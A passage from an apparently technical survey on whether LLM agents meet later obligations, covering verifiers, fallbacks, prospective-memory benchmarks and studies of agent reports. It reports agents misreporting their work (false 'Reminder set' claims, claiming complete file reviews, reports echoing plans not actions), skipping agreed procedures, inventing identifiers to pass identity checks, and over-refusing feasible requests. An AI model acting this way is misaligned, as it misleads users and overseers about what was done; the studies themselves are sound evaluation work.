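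For a language-model agent, the method would work for duties that the surrounding program can carry out itself. A duty such as "find the cause of the failure" would have to go back to the agent, which amounts to prompting it again.

### The verifier tax

Blocking actions can also make it harder for an agent to finish its task. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule. They call this the *verifier tax*.

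The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,970 runs on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the versions with a verifier, the same model planned, acted and checked each action before execution. It could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway so that the conversation could continue.

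The 94% figure is less clear than the survey's summary suggests. According to the abstract, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but according to the introduction, it intercepted such actions in up to 94% of runs. A run with ten violations counts toward the second figure even if the verifier stops only one. The study also uses "verifier tax" differently, to mean longer conversations and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

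In some of the other 95% of tasks, the agent reached the right result by a forbidden route, often by inventing a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. These are safety failures rather than unfinished tasks. The finding most relevant to liveness is the share of runs that succeeded after at least one intervention, which ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the simpler tasks to nearly zero on the complex shop tasks. This doesn't show that blocking caused the failures, because harder tasks probably lead to both more blocks and more failures.

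The study does not test an eventual obligation. Its safety rules require identification, confirmation and genuine data before an action, but none requires the agent to act later. Runs also ended after 15 or 30 turns, depending on the model, so a task that would have taken one more turn counts the same as one the agent would never have finished.

Agent-C's results on the same benchmark suggest that enforcing rules does not have to result in a low success rate. With Qwen3-8B, another small model, the share of shop tasks completed within the rules rose from 11.3% without restrictions to 42.1% with Agent-C. The two studies differ in their models, rules and turn limits, so the comparison is loose. One plausible reason for the difference is that Agent-C checks calls with a solver instead of relying on the same small model to judge itself. Dantas and colleagues also caution that the verifier tax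 rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

### When the agent still does not act

Suppose the backup agent has not reported by minute 60, and neither a reminder nor a completion gate has helped. The program that runs it has four main options:

| Fallback | What the program does | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Ends the run | No report, but no further cost | May cut off an agent that is nearly finished |
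| Retry | Starts the agent again | A report, if the problem was temporary | May repeat the same failure |
| Default action | Sends a status message based on the log | News, but no explanation of the failure | May pass for the real report |
| Handover | Gives the request and the trace to an engineer | A report, if the engineer has time | The engineer may not respond |

A timeout limits the cost of a stall but leaves the obligation open, so it needs one of the other options after it.

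Retries work well against random faults. If each attempt fails independently 30% of the time, three attempts all fail only 2.7% of the time. But if the agent always stalls on the same 10% of requests, retrying doesn't help unless something changes between attempts. Sah and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero, which makes a model's choices nearly deterministic, so a second attempt could differ mainly because of the verifier's criticism.

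A default action doesn't depend on the model. For example, the program can send "Request 12 is still open after 60 minutes; the agent last read the disk log". It should record this message as a missed-deadline notice, not as *report(12)*. Otherwise the log would show every request as answered, and an agent trained on that label could learn to leave reporting to the program.

The right default depends on the kind of rule. When the verifier in the Sah study has rejected three attempts, carrying out the last one keeps the conversation going but reduces safety. For a payment or a deletion, the safer default is to do nothing and tell someone. If the agent is obliged to send news, though, doing nothing violates that obligation.

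For the backup agent, a designer could combine these options in a program that reminds the agent at minute 50, sends the user a status message at minute 60, and pages the engineer on duty at minute 65 if the message can't be delivered. Someone then hears about the problem by minute 65, as long as the clock, the program and one of the two channels work. The program has to run separately from the agent so that a hanging tool call doesn't stop it too. Its messages only report that there is a problem, and the agent or the engineer still has to diagnose it.

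### When the action has become wrong

An action that was due an hour ago may no longer be right. The user may have withdrawn the request or fixed the backup, and a server restart that was harmless at night may interrupt people's work in the morning. A fallback should therefore check whether the obligation still holds before it acts. Exceptions in the SLEEC rules and waivers in AgenticRei serve this purpose, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of.

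A completion gate can also accept outdated evidence. Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes to files and other things that earlier checks had relied on. Without version tracking, the outdated passes still counted toward completion after every change. When SpecHarness tracked versions, it cancelled all the affected passes, and 218 of the 228 affected tasks recovered after repairs.

An action may have succeeded even if the agent gets no reply. If a payment call times out, the bank may have made the payment before the connection failed, and a retry could pay twice. The usual protection is to give each payment an identifier so that the bank ignores a repeat. A duplicate status message does little harm, which is another reason to prefer messages as default actions.

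A completion gate can create the same problem if it accepts only a resolved incident ticket, because an agent that can't stop the attack can then finish only by falsely marking the ticket as resolved. The earlier ticket rule avoids this by also accepting escalation to the incident response team.

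## Experiments on acting at the right later time

An agent only needs a reminder at minute 50 if it would otherwise forget to report. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention later, while busy with something else, *prospective memory*. People use it to take a pill at nine in the evening or to pass on a message when a colleague walks in. Recalling the message when someone asks for it uses *retrospective memory*.

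Suppose the user tells the backup agent, "When the new disk arrives, restart the backup." As a formula, this is

G(arrived implies F≤k restart) and (not restart W arrived).

The first half is a response property with a deadline, and the second forbids restarting the backup too early. A useful experiment has to score both halves, because an agent can satisfy the first by restarting the backup at every step and the second by never restarting it.

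### A simulated week

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect prospective memory. A language model works through seven simulated days with 80 steps in total. At each step:

1. The model reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and a menu of actions. The menu mixes assigned tasks with lures, which are actions that nobody asked for.
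2. It can query 11 hidden channels, including the clock, email and an appointment portal.
3. It picks one of three ways to continue the scene, along with any actions from the menu that it considers due.

The week contains 81 scored tasks. One is to send an email at 11:50, which requires checking the clock. Another is to complete a form once it appears in the appointment portal. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later day, such as bringing a pickup code when the agent notices the light on a parcel locker. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or change a task. Liu and Gabriel checked that a program playing perfectly could complete every task on time.

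They score the week with *F1*, which penalises both missed and false actions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions that the model chose, FP the number it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it did not choose. All three are totals for the week, but a single step with three due actions shows how the measure works:

| The model chooses | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
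|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| two of them | 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| one of them and one lure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| all three and five lures | 3 | 5 | 0 | 55% |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

This measures whether the model meets deadlines, not liveness. If the model responds to an event one step late, the formula counts a miss at the right step and a false action at the next. It therefore penalizes acting late more than never acting, although a user waiting for a report would prefer a late one to none.

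The simulation is also easier than real work in some ways. The menu shows the due action at the right moment, so the model only has to recognise it. The program calls the model at every step, so the model never has to restart itself. The other activity is a choice such as pouring coffee or toasting bread, and its quality doesn't affect the score. In a later study, one model finished the whole simulated week in 1.3 minutes.

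### Heartbeats and ledgers

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. In one, the model kept a ledger of up to five pending tasks and rewrote it at every step. Three others used a *heartbeat*, a periodic message that suggests channels to check without revealing their contents. The model either had the option to switch on the heartbeat or received it automatically every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. In the last three set-ups, three helper models suggested queries and actions, and either a coordinator or a vote decided what to do.

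| Set-up | Mean F1 | Tasks from an earlier day done on time | Changed tasks done on time | False actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 | 106 |
| Task ledger | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 | 118 |
| Heartbeat, model's choice | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 422 | 172 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 | 203 |
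| Helpers and coordinator | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Helpers, majority vote | 37.2% | 17.9% | 38.9% | 655 | 1,661 |
| Helpers, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 16.1% | 23.6% | 279 | 1,661 |

The counts of false actions and queries are totals for all eight models. The 65.1% is the average over the eight models, according to the paper's tables, although the abstract attributes it to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest of any model.

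The 30-minute heartbeat led to 97 more queries and 290 more false actions than no aid. It seems to have prompted the models to act more than to check. The instructions may have contributed, since they include the sentence "If you are unsure, you may still act; that is allowed."

The optional heartbeat's lead depends on Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, which went from 42.0% without aid to 71.9% with the optional heartbeat. If that model is left out, the ledger leads with 65.0%, against 64.1% for the optional heartbeat. Each model ran only once in each set-up, always on the same week, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no aid. The large increase in false actions caused by automatic heartbeats is clearer than the ranking of the better set-ups.

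The models took the fewest false actions with the ledger, but completed only 21 of 56 tasks from an earlier day, compared with 25 without aid. The ledger's five-entry limit may have pushed out tasks that were still days away.

Tasks that depended on hidden channels other than the clock were the hardest. Models with the optional heartbeat completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required another channel, and no set-up completed more than 16.7% of the tasks in the second group. The coordinator set-up completed only 5.0% of them, although its helpers made over eight times as many queries as the models with the 30-minute heartbeat. More checking therefore doesn't help much if the agent checks the wrong channel or misjudges what it finds.

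Agents are not always good at choosing when to check. *SentinelBench* (2026) compared monitoring agents that had a tool for waiting until something happened with agents that could only sleep for a chosen time. The agents with the sleep tool often slept for just 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all. With GPT-5.4, the median task cost 5.1 times as much with the sleep tool, but the agents completed no more tasks.

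A program can also watch for an event and wake the model only when it occurs. *HiMe* (2026) tested this with a health agent that monitors data from wearable devices. Compared with checks on a fixed schedule, event triggers raised the share of planted anomalies found with Qwen3-8B from 69% to 89% and cut token use by a factor of 76. Two larger models found somewhat fewer anomalies with triggers. These figures cover only cases in which the trigger fired, so they exclude anomalies missed because the trigger condition was wrong. For the backup agent, a designer could use the disk's delivery notice as the trigger and add an infrequent scheduled check in case the notice never comes.

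### Remembering without acting

An agent may fail to act because it has lost the relevant information or because it doesn't use information it still has. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tasks that help separate these causes. In one, a user mentions that a cello is in the boot of the car, talks about other things, and later says "I've arrived". The model should bring up the cello without being asked. In a matching test, the model is asked directly where the cello is.

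GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave reminders unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest. The model could still find the information but often failed to connect it with the user's arrival.

Nobody in these conversations asks for a reminder. When the researchers added such a request, without saying what would trigger the reminder, GPT-4.1's score on tasks like the cello task rose from 57.4% to 100%, and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. The scores with the request are more relevant to a duty that the user states outright, such as reporting back. But even with the request, the score in the shorter conversations fell from 100% to 60.2% if the user's last message also asked for something else.

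Hard work between learning the fact and meeting the trigger also reduced the number of reminders. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B solved a competition maths problem during that interval. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took 50,000. A backup agent may likewise forget a check-in during a difficult investigation.

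*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) studied forgetting within a single answer. The prompts combined a formatting instruction with other work, and a program checked whether the answer followed the instruction. Across more than 8,000 prompts, three models followed 86% to 89% of the instructions when they had no other work, but only 67% to 72% when they also had to solve five maths problems.

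Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the answer. With one added maths problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on certain words fell by at most 6 points. These figures are rough because each type of instruction had only six prompts.

Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every word, whereas the required closing phrase matters only once, long after the instruction. Another, simpler explanation is that a model which has forgotten its instructions will usually avoid the banned words anyway, just as an idle agent deletes nothing, but is very unlikely to produce the required phrase by chance.

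Stating the instruction prominently and repeating a general reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. But this version also left out the original writing task, such as an essay, so the models had less to do. When a prompt contained several instructions, the reminder's effect ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, but each condition had only ten prompts.

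### Keeping the list of duties in code

A model that rewrites its own list of duties can drop one by mistake. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) therefore moved the bookkeeping into ordinary code. Each duty is a record with a trigger, an action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. The model extracts duties from the text and judges whether an event has occurred. The code compares times, updates the records and leaves out duties that are no longer pending.

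With DeepSeek-Chat, this raised F1 on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 82.9%. The agent completed all seven tasks from an earlier day, but missed four of them without the records. False actions rose slightly, from five to seven. With Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, F1 rose from 4.2% to 66.2%. Memory systems that retrieve notes similar to the current text scored 46.5% to 58.3% with DeepSeek-Chat, which was worse than using no memory. The 82.9% result is about four points above GPT-5.4's 79.1%, which is a better comparison for a best result than the 65.1% average Zhao and Wu use.

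*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, Pro-Memory, which links every pending duty to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model decides whether to act, query a channel, wait, or close the duty because someone has fulfilled or withdrawn it. A second check can block a proposed action. A one-off duty closes once the agent has acted on it.

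With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro-Memory raised F1 on PM-Bench from 52.2% to 76.0% and cut false actions from 18 to 8. It averaged 73.2% over five models, compared with 47.9% without memory. The closest competitor averaged 69.5%. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, which uses a separate memory agent to follow the run and decide when to insert a reminder. The method beat Pro-Memory on one of the five models.

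Part of Pro-Memory's lead came from an optional component that learns from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. The competing methods received no such feedback. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory led the strongest competitor by an average of 3.9 points with this component and 1.9 without it.

When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending duties at every new event, F1 fell by only about two points. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered F1 by 8.45 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than doubled false actions. Success on PM-Bench may therefore depend less on storing duties than on judging when they are due, probably because the model can still read much of the week in its context. An agent whose job runs over many separate sessions would depend more on its stored list of duties.

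These results come from models that are no longer the strongest. None of the three studies that used PM-Bench tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, although Bei and colleagues used both to help run their experiments. Newer models may well score higher, but better general ability does not guarantee better timing. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and agent programs on scenarios lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. The correlation between how well an agent did useful work and how well it timed that work was only 0.31. The agents had particular trouble postponing work that competed with the user's current task.

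### Missing a duty or acting when nothing is due

TriggerBench also includes conversations in which a reminder is no longer needed, for instance because the user has already restored a security setting. The model should then not give the reminder.

| Model | Reminds when it should | Reminds when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 90% | 57% |
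| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 98% | 56% |

The GPT-5.2 versions miss few duties but often give unneeded reminders. More reasoning reduced the misses without adding unneeded reminders, so the reasoning itself does not seem to cause them.

The benchmark's overall score partly hides this problem because 976 of its 1,265 tasks call for a reminder. A model that always gave the relevant reminder, needed or not, would score 77%, which is higher than the scores of seven of the nine models tested without added memory.

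In practice, occasions for staying silent may be far more common. If there were ten for every duty that is due, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort would miss 2 of every 100 duties and give about 560 false reminders. GPT-4o would miss 37 and give about 170. GPT-5.2 would then be the better choice only if missing a duty is at least 11 times as bad as giving a false reminder, which is plausible for an unreported backup failure but not for routine news. The benchmark's silent cases are deliberately difficult, so the real number of false reminders would probably be lower.

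A false action can reduce the user's trust as well as briefly distract them. In a study by Oh and colleagues with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after an agent had once intervened more or less than the participant wanted, even when the result was correct.

Better records can reduce false actions without causing more misses. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on timelines of 200 everyday events. In a typical case, the user runs out of oat milk and passes a grocery shop days later. In other versions, the user has already bought the milk, never ran out, or doesn't pass a shop. GPT-5.4 with the full history gave the right help for 77.2% of the intentions but also intervened in 24.0% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 48.8% and 5.3%.

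The researchers' own system, built on a much smaller model, helped with 66.7% of the intentions, with 4.3% false interventions. It links each observation to later events that change or settle it. Without these links, it helped with the same share of intentions, but false interventions rose to 14.7%. The researchers had trained their model on similar timelines, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven, but the comparison with and without links isn't affected. The backup agent's list of duties should therefore also record events that settle a duty, such as the user fixing the backup.

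## Experiments on promises and reports

An agent that remembers to report on time can still send a false report, or promise a report that it has no way to send. For example, if the backup agent runs only when the user writes to it, it can't keep the promise "I'll tell you when the new disk arrives", because nothing will start it when the disk comes.

### Promises that nothing can keep

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on Singh's notion of a commitment and ask whether the agent could fulfil it at all. Answering this takes only the agent's reply, its tool calls and a list of what its tools and surrounding program can do, so a checker can judge a promise as soon as the agent makes it. They count three kinds of failure:

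- An *empty commitment* is a promise that nothing in the set-up can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from an agent without a scheduler.
- An *unanchored* promise is feasible, but the agent does not make the tool call that would secure it. It promises a reminder at nine and never creates one.
- A *false action claim* reports something as done, such as "Reminder set", although no tool call did it.

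The benchmark has 293 requests for something to happen later: a reminder, news of an event, a call back, a delivery, or remembering a fact in the next conversation. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five set-ups. The set-ups varied in whether the model played a general assistant or a customer support agent, and in whether the prompt stated what the agent could do after its reply. The table shows the results for the general assistant when the prompt did not state this.

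| Set-up | Tools | Responses that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | none | 45.9% |
| Base tools | clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | base tools, scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | base tools, notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Tickets | base tools, tickets and escalation to a human team | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty commitment and 8.7% contained a false action claim. In another 41.2%, the model truthfully declined or explained how users could get the result themselves.

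Each tool removed only the failures it addressed. Models given a scheduler almost stopped making empty promises to act later, but they still made empty promises to send emails or remember preferences. The agent's role also affected what it promised. Without tools, 27.3% of the support agent's commitments were promises that someone else would act, such as "A colleague will call you back", compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

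Models also failed to use tools they had. With a scheduler, they left 7.6% of the promises that needed a call unanchored, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. With memory, three of the four models saved a note in under 20% of responses and made false claims in 11% to 16%. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, saved a note in 63% of responses and made false claims in 2%. But without tools it failed in half of its responses, so a model that promises readily may also use tools readily.

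The 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. Across both roles, models without tools failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but on only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. The failure rate was 26.2% on requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% on those from customer support. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where users seldom asked for anything to happen later, the checker found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed.

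### Three fixes and their cost

Tang and colleagues tested three fixes:

1. State the facts. The prompt explains when the agent runs and what it remembers, without giving instructions.
2. Add instructions. The prompt names the tool for each kind of later action, forbids promises and completion claims without a tool call, and asks for a plain admission when no tool fits.
3. Check and rewrite. A checker reads each finished reply, and the model rewrites the ones it flags.

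A fix could also make an agent refuse too much, so they measured *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that the set-up allowed the agent to fulfil. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
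| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Over-refusal cannot occur without tools, because none of the requests is feasible there. With memory, rewriting raised it by 5.0 points.

Rewriting the replies looks best, but it leaves the tool calls unchanged, so a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest reply and still no reminder. When a promise is feasible, a designer could instead return the flagged reply to the model and ask for the missing call, much as SpecHarness returns an unmet requirement. The same checker selects the replies to rewrite and scores the results, so any failure it misses is not counted before or after the fix. This probably makes the fix look somewhat more complete than it is.

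### Who checked the labels

GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the responses, together with fixed rules about what each set-up allows. Two people annotated 300 responses to test the labels, and both read 100 of them. They agreed almost perfectly on the outcome (κ = 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The automatic labels matched theirs in 77% of cases (κ = 0.70).

The checker caught 92% of the failures that the annotators found, but they judged only 69% of the responses it flagged to be failures. The false alarms were typically honest refusals or clarifying questions that the checker mistook for promises. Corrected for these false alarms, the failure rate without tools is still at least 31.5%.

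GPT-6.1 Sol also took the test itself, in a separate run with different sampling settings. Without tools and with nothing stated, it failed in 4.4% of responses. With a scheduler, it left 1.2% of promises unanchored, and the margin of error includes zero. It made no false action claims in any set-up. But it judged its own replies, and the annotators checked only those of the open-weight models. Better judging is unlikely to remove a tenfold difference, but an independent judge is needed to establish the exact figure.

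### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Sometimes an agent can do what it promised but does something else. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared the replies of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with their tool logs in 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either open them one by one or process them all in a single batch call. Under the default wording, no model opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to open them one by one in all ten of its sessions.

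That result is weaker than it sounds, because the paper quotes the default wording only as "check these files", which doesn't forbid batch reading. An explicit ban worked for four of the six models. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read all the files individually, Gemini 2.5 Flash read 93% that way and Mistral Small 90%. Llama 3.3 read only 10% individually and GPT-4o none.

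Two further experiments help to locate the cause. When Shin removed the batch tool, the average share of files that three models read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Two of the models reached 100%, so they had been able to follow the procedure but had taken the shortcut. Llama reached only 24%. In a different task, models had to find and mask personal data before analysing it. They skipped the masking in 96% of sessions even though no batch tool was available, so removing shortcuts does not always make models perform the required step.

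Reading the replies revealed little of this. Nine people who saw only the text identified none of 15 compliant sessions by majority vote. Language models that judged the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Shin also offers a proof that text alone cannot reveal the gap, but it assumes that the hidden part of the behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

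### Claiming a complete review

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviews that they could finish. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as a payment service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how it had scoped the review. The files fitted into every model's context window, and the researchers had not broken any tools. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

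The researchers had planted defects in the files, and another language model judged whether each report mentioned them.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

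Agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

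In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents or forbade them to. Delegation generally increased the share of runs in which agents opened every file, but it did not make their reports more honest. When a delegated review was incomplete, the report still misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards a convincing final report whether or not the agent did the work, though they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation for why its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which was that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps learning to admit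 that a task is impossible does not carry over to admitting that a tedious one is unfinished. The rates may not apply to other work, because the researchers used only five scenarios and made them lengthy after simpler ones had failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. They compared the agent's written plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions, which is not in itself a fault, because a typical session had 59 actions and a summary should omit most of them.

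Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This is not evidence of failure either, because developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had departed from its plan. The question is whether the report admits the change. To study this, the researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as "read" and "write", and computed

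divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |P| is the number of steps in P. Suppose the backup agent plans to read, write and execute, but only reads three files, then reports that it read and wrote. The divergence is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The repair index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is positive because the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

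Across 2,327 sessions, the repair index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because at zero divergence the log contains the whole plan in order, so the repair index cannot be positive. The result is consistent with agents reporting what they had planned instead of what they did, but does not show how often they do so. The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. Its judgments agreed poorly with human coding (κ = 0.185), so they draw no conclusion from its finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

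Human annotation gives a better estimate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

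In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". It had carried out every step, but the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. A check that only tests for the right tool calls would accept this report. Users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to sort out such problems.

### Telling three causes apart

A user who never gets a promised reminder cannot tell whether the agent lacked the means to send it or failed to follow through. In either case, the agent may also have falsely reported "Reminder set". To distinguish these failures, an experiment has to record what the agent could do, what it did and what it told the user. For example, if the user asks the backup agent to restart the backup when the new disk arrives and the agent schedules nothing, the experiment also has to record whether the agent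 could have scheduled the restart and what it told the user.

| Scheduler available? | What the agent tells the user | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| no | "I'll restart it when the disk arrives" | no means, empty promise |
| no | "I can't wait for the disk" | no means, truthful report |
| yes | "I'll restart it when the disk arrives" | no follow-through |
| yes | "The restart is scheduled" | no follow-through, misreporting |
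| yes | "I haven't scheduled the restart" | no follow-through, truthful report |

Tang and colleagues come closest to this design because they vary the means and inspect both the calls and the reply. When the agent had no tools, stating the facts removed just under half of the failures, so missing information explains only part of the problem. However, the experiment ends with the reply, so it can't show whether the agent later acts, and a reminder for the wrong day counts as secured.

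For finished work, the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues separate the causes better than the real sessions do. Every agent had the means to do the review, the log shows whether it followed through, and the report shows whether it admitted the gap. The real sessions can't show why an agent abandoned a step, because nobody controlled whether the agent could still carry it out or whether the step was still useful. A fuller experiment would give agents the same long task with and without the necessary tool, and compare the log, the final report and the actual result.

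### What "I could not do this" should count as

Suppose the user asks the backup agent to find the fault and repair it, and the agent truthfully replies that it could not. If the reply names the failed job and the causes ruled out, it fulfils the duty to report, as defined in the backup agent's specification. It neither fulfils the duty to repair nor releases the agent from it. A designer can record the admission as a separate event, *unable(r)*:

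- G(asked(r) implies F≤60 (repaired(r) or unable(r) or released(r)))
- G(unable(r) implies F≤60 (handover(r) or released(r)))

Under the second rule, the program that runs the agent passes the repair to an engineer unless someone withdraws the request.

The admission also has to be true. With a scheduler, Qwen3.5 9B had an over-refusal rate of 15%, so a model's "I can't" is sometimes wrong. Admissions after an attempt may be more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. All nine claimed completion, and none were among the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The program could therefore set *unable(r)* only if no suitable tool exists or the log shows a failed attempt. Timing also matters, because a user who gets this reply at once can ask someone else, while one who gets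 it at minute 59 has already waited nearly an hour.

In training, the reward for truthfully admitting that a task is unfinished has to be higher than the average reward for a false claim, but well below the reward for finishing. Suppose a completed repair earns 1, and a false claim earns 1 if it passes and 0 if a checker catches it. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares reports with logs, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to look for them. A false claim would then earn about 0.13 on average with the better checker and 0.40 with the simpler one, so an admission has to earn more than that. But if an admission earned 0.9, finishing the repair would earn only 0.1 more, and the agent might give up whenever the work became difficult.

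## Endless loops and stalls in real projects and recorded runs

Agents also get stuck in ordinary use, outside tests designed to make them fail. Researchers have looked for such cases in published code and in recorded runs, where "stuck" can mean at least four things:

| Failure | What the trace shows | For the backup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The same or similar steps recur | It reads the same log over and over |
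| Halt | Nothing happens, or the agent only waits | It waits for permission from a user on holiday |
| Mutual waiting | Several agents each wait for another | It waits for a second agent's disk report, while that agent waits to hear which disk to check |
| Early stop | The run ends with the obligation still open | It reads one log and stops |

The first three can leave "eventually reports" undecided forever. An early stop breaks the rule against stopping before reporting, so a program can detect it at once.

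### Finding loops in source code

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for potentially endless loops in an agent's code before the agent runs. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) Ordinary code checkers miss many of these loops because agent frameworks hide them. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares which step may follow which, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan therefore has to reconstruct the loops:

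1. It parses a project's Python code and records every loop, model call, tool call, limit and stored message in a common format that covers eight frameworks.
2. It joins these records into a graph of what can run after what, including retries after errors and handoffs between agents.
3. It picks out cycles that the agent can actually reach and that contain model or tool calls or keep adding to stored data.
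4. For each cycle, it works out what decides whether to go round again, such as a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool result or an error.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A 20-turn cap on one agent does not bound an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.
6. A language model discards candidates that turn out to be harmless, and two researchers read the rest.

The main example is a function in the open-source project bisheng that calls a model. If the model requests a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools. The function has no limit on rounds or time, and the conversation grows with every round. A check like AgentProof's, which tests only whether an exit remains reachable, would probably pass this code because the loop has an exit. IAL-Scan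 flags it because the exit depends entirely on the model's output.

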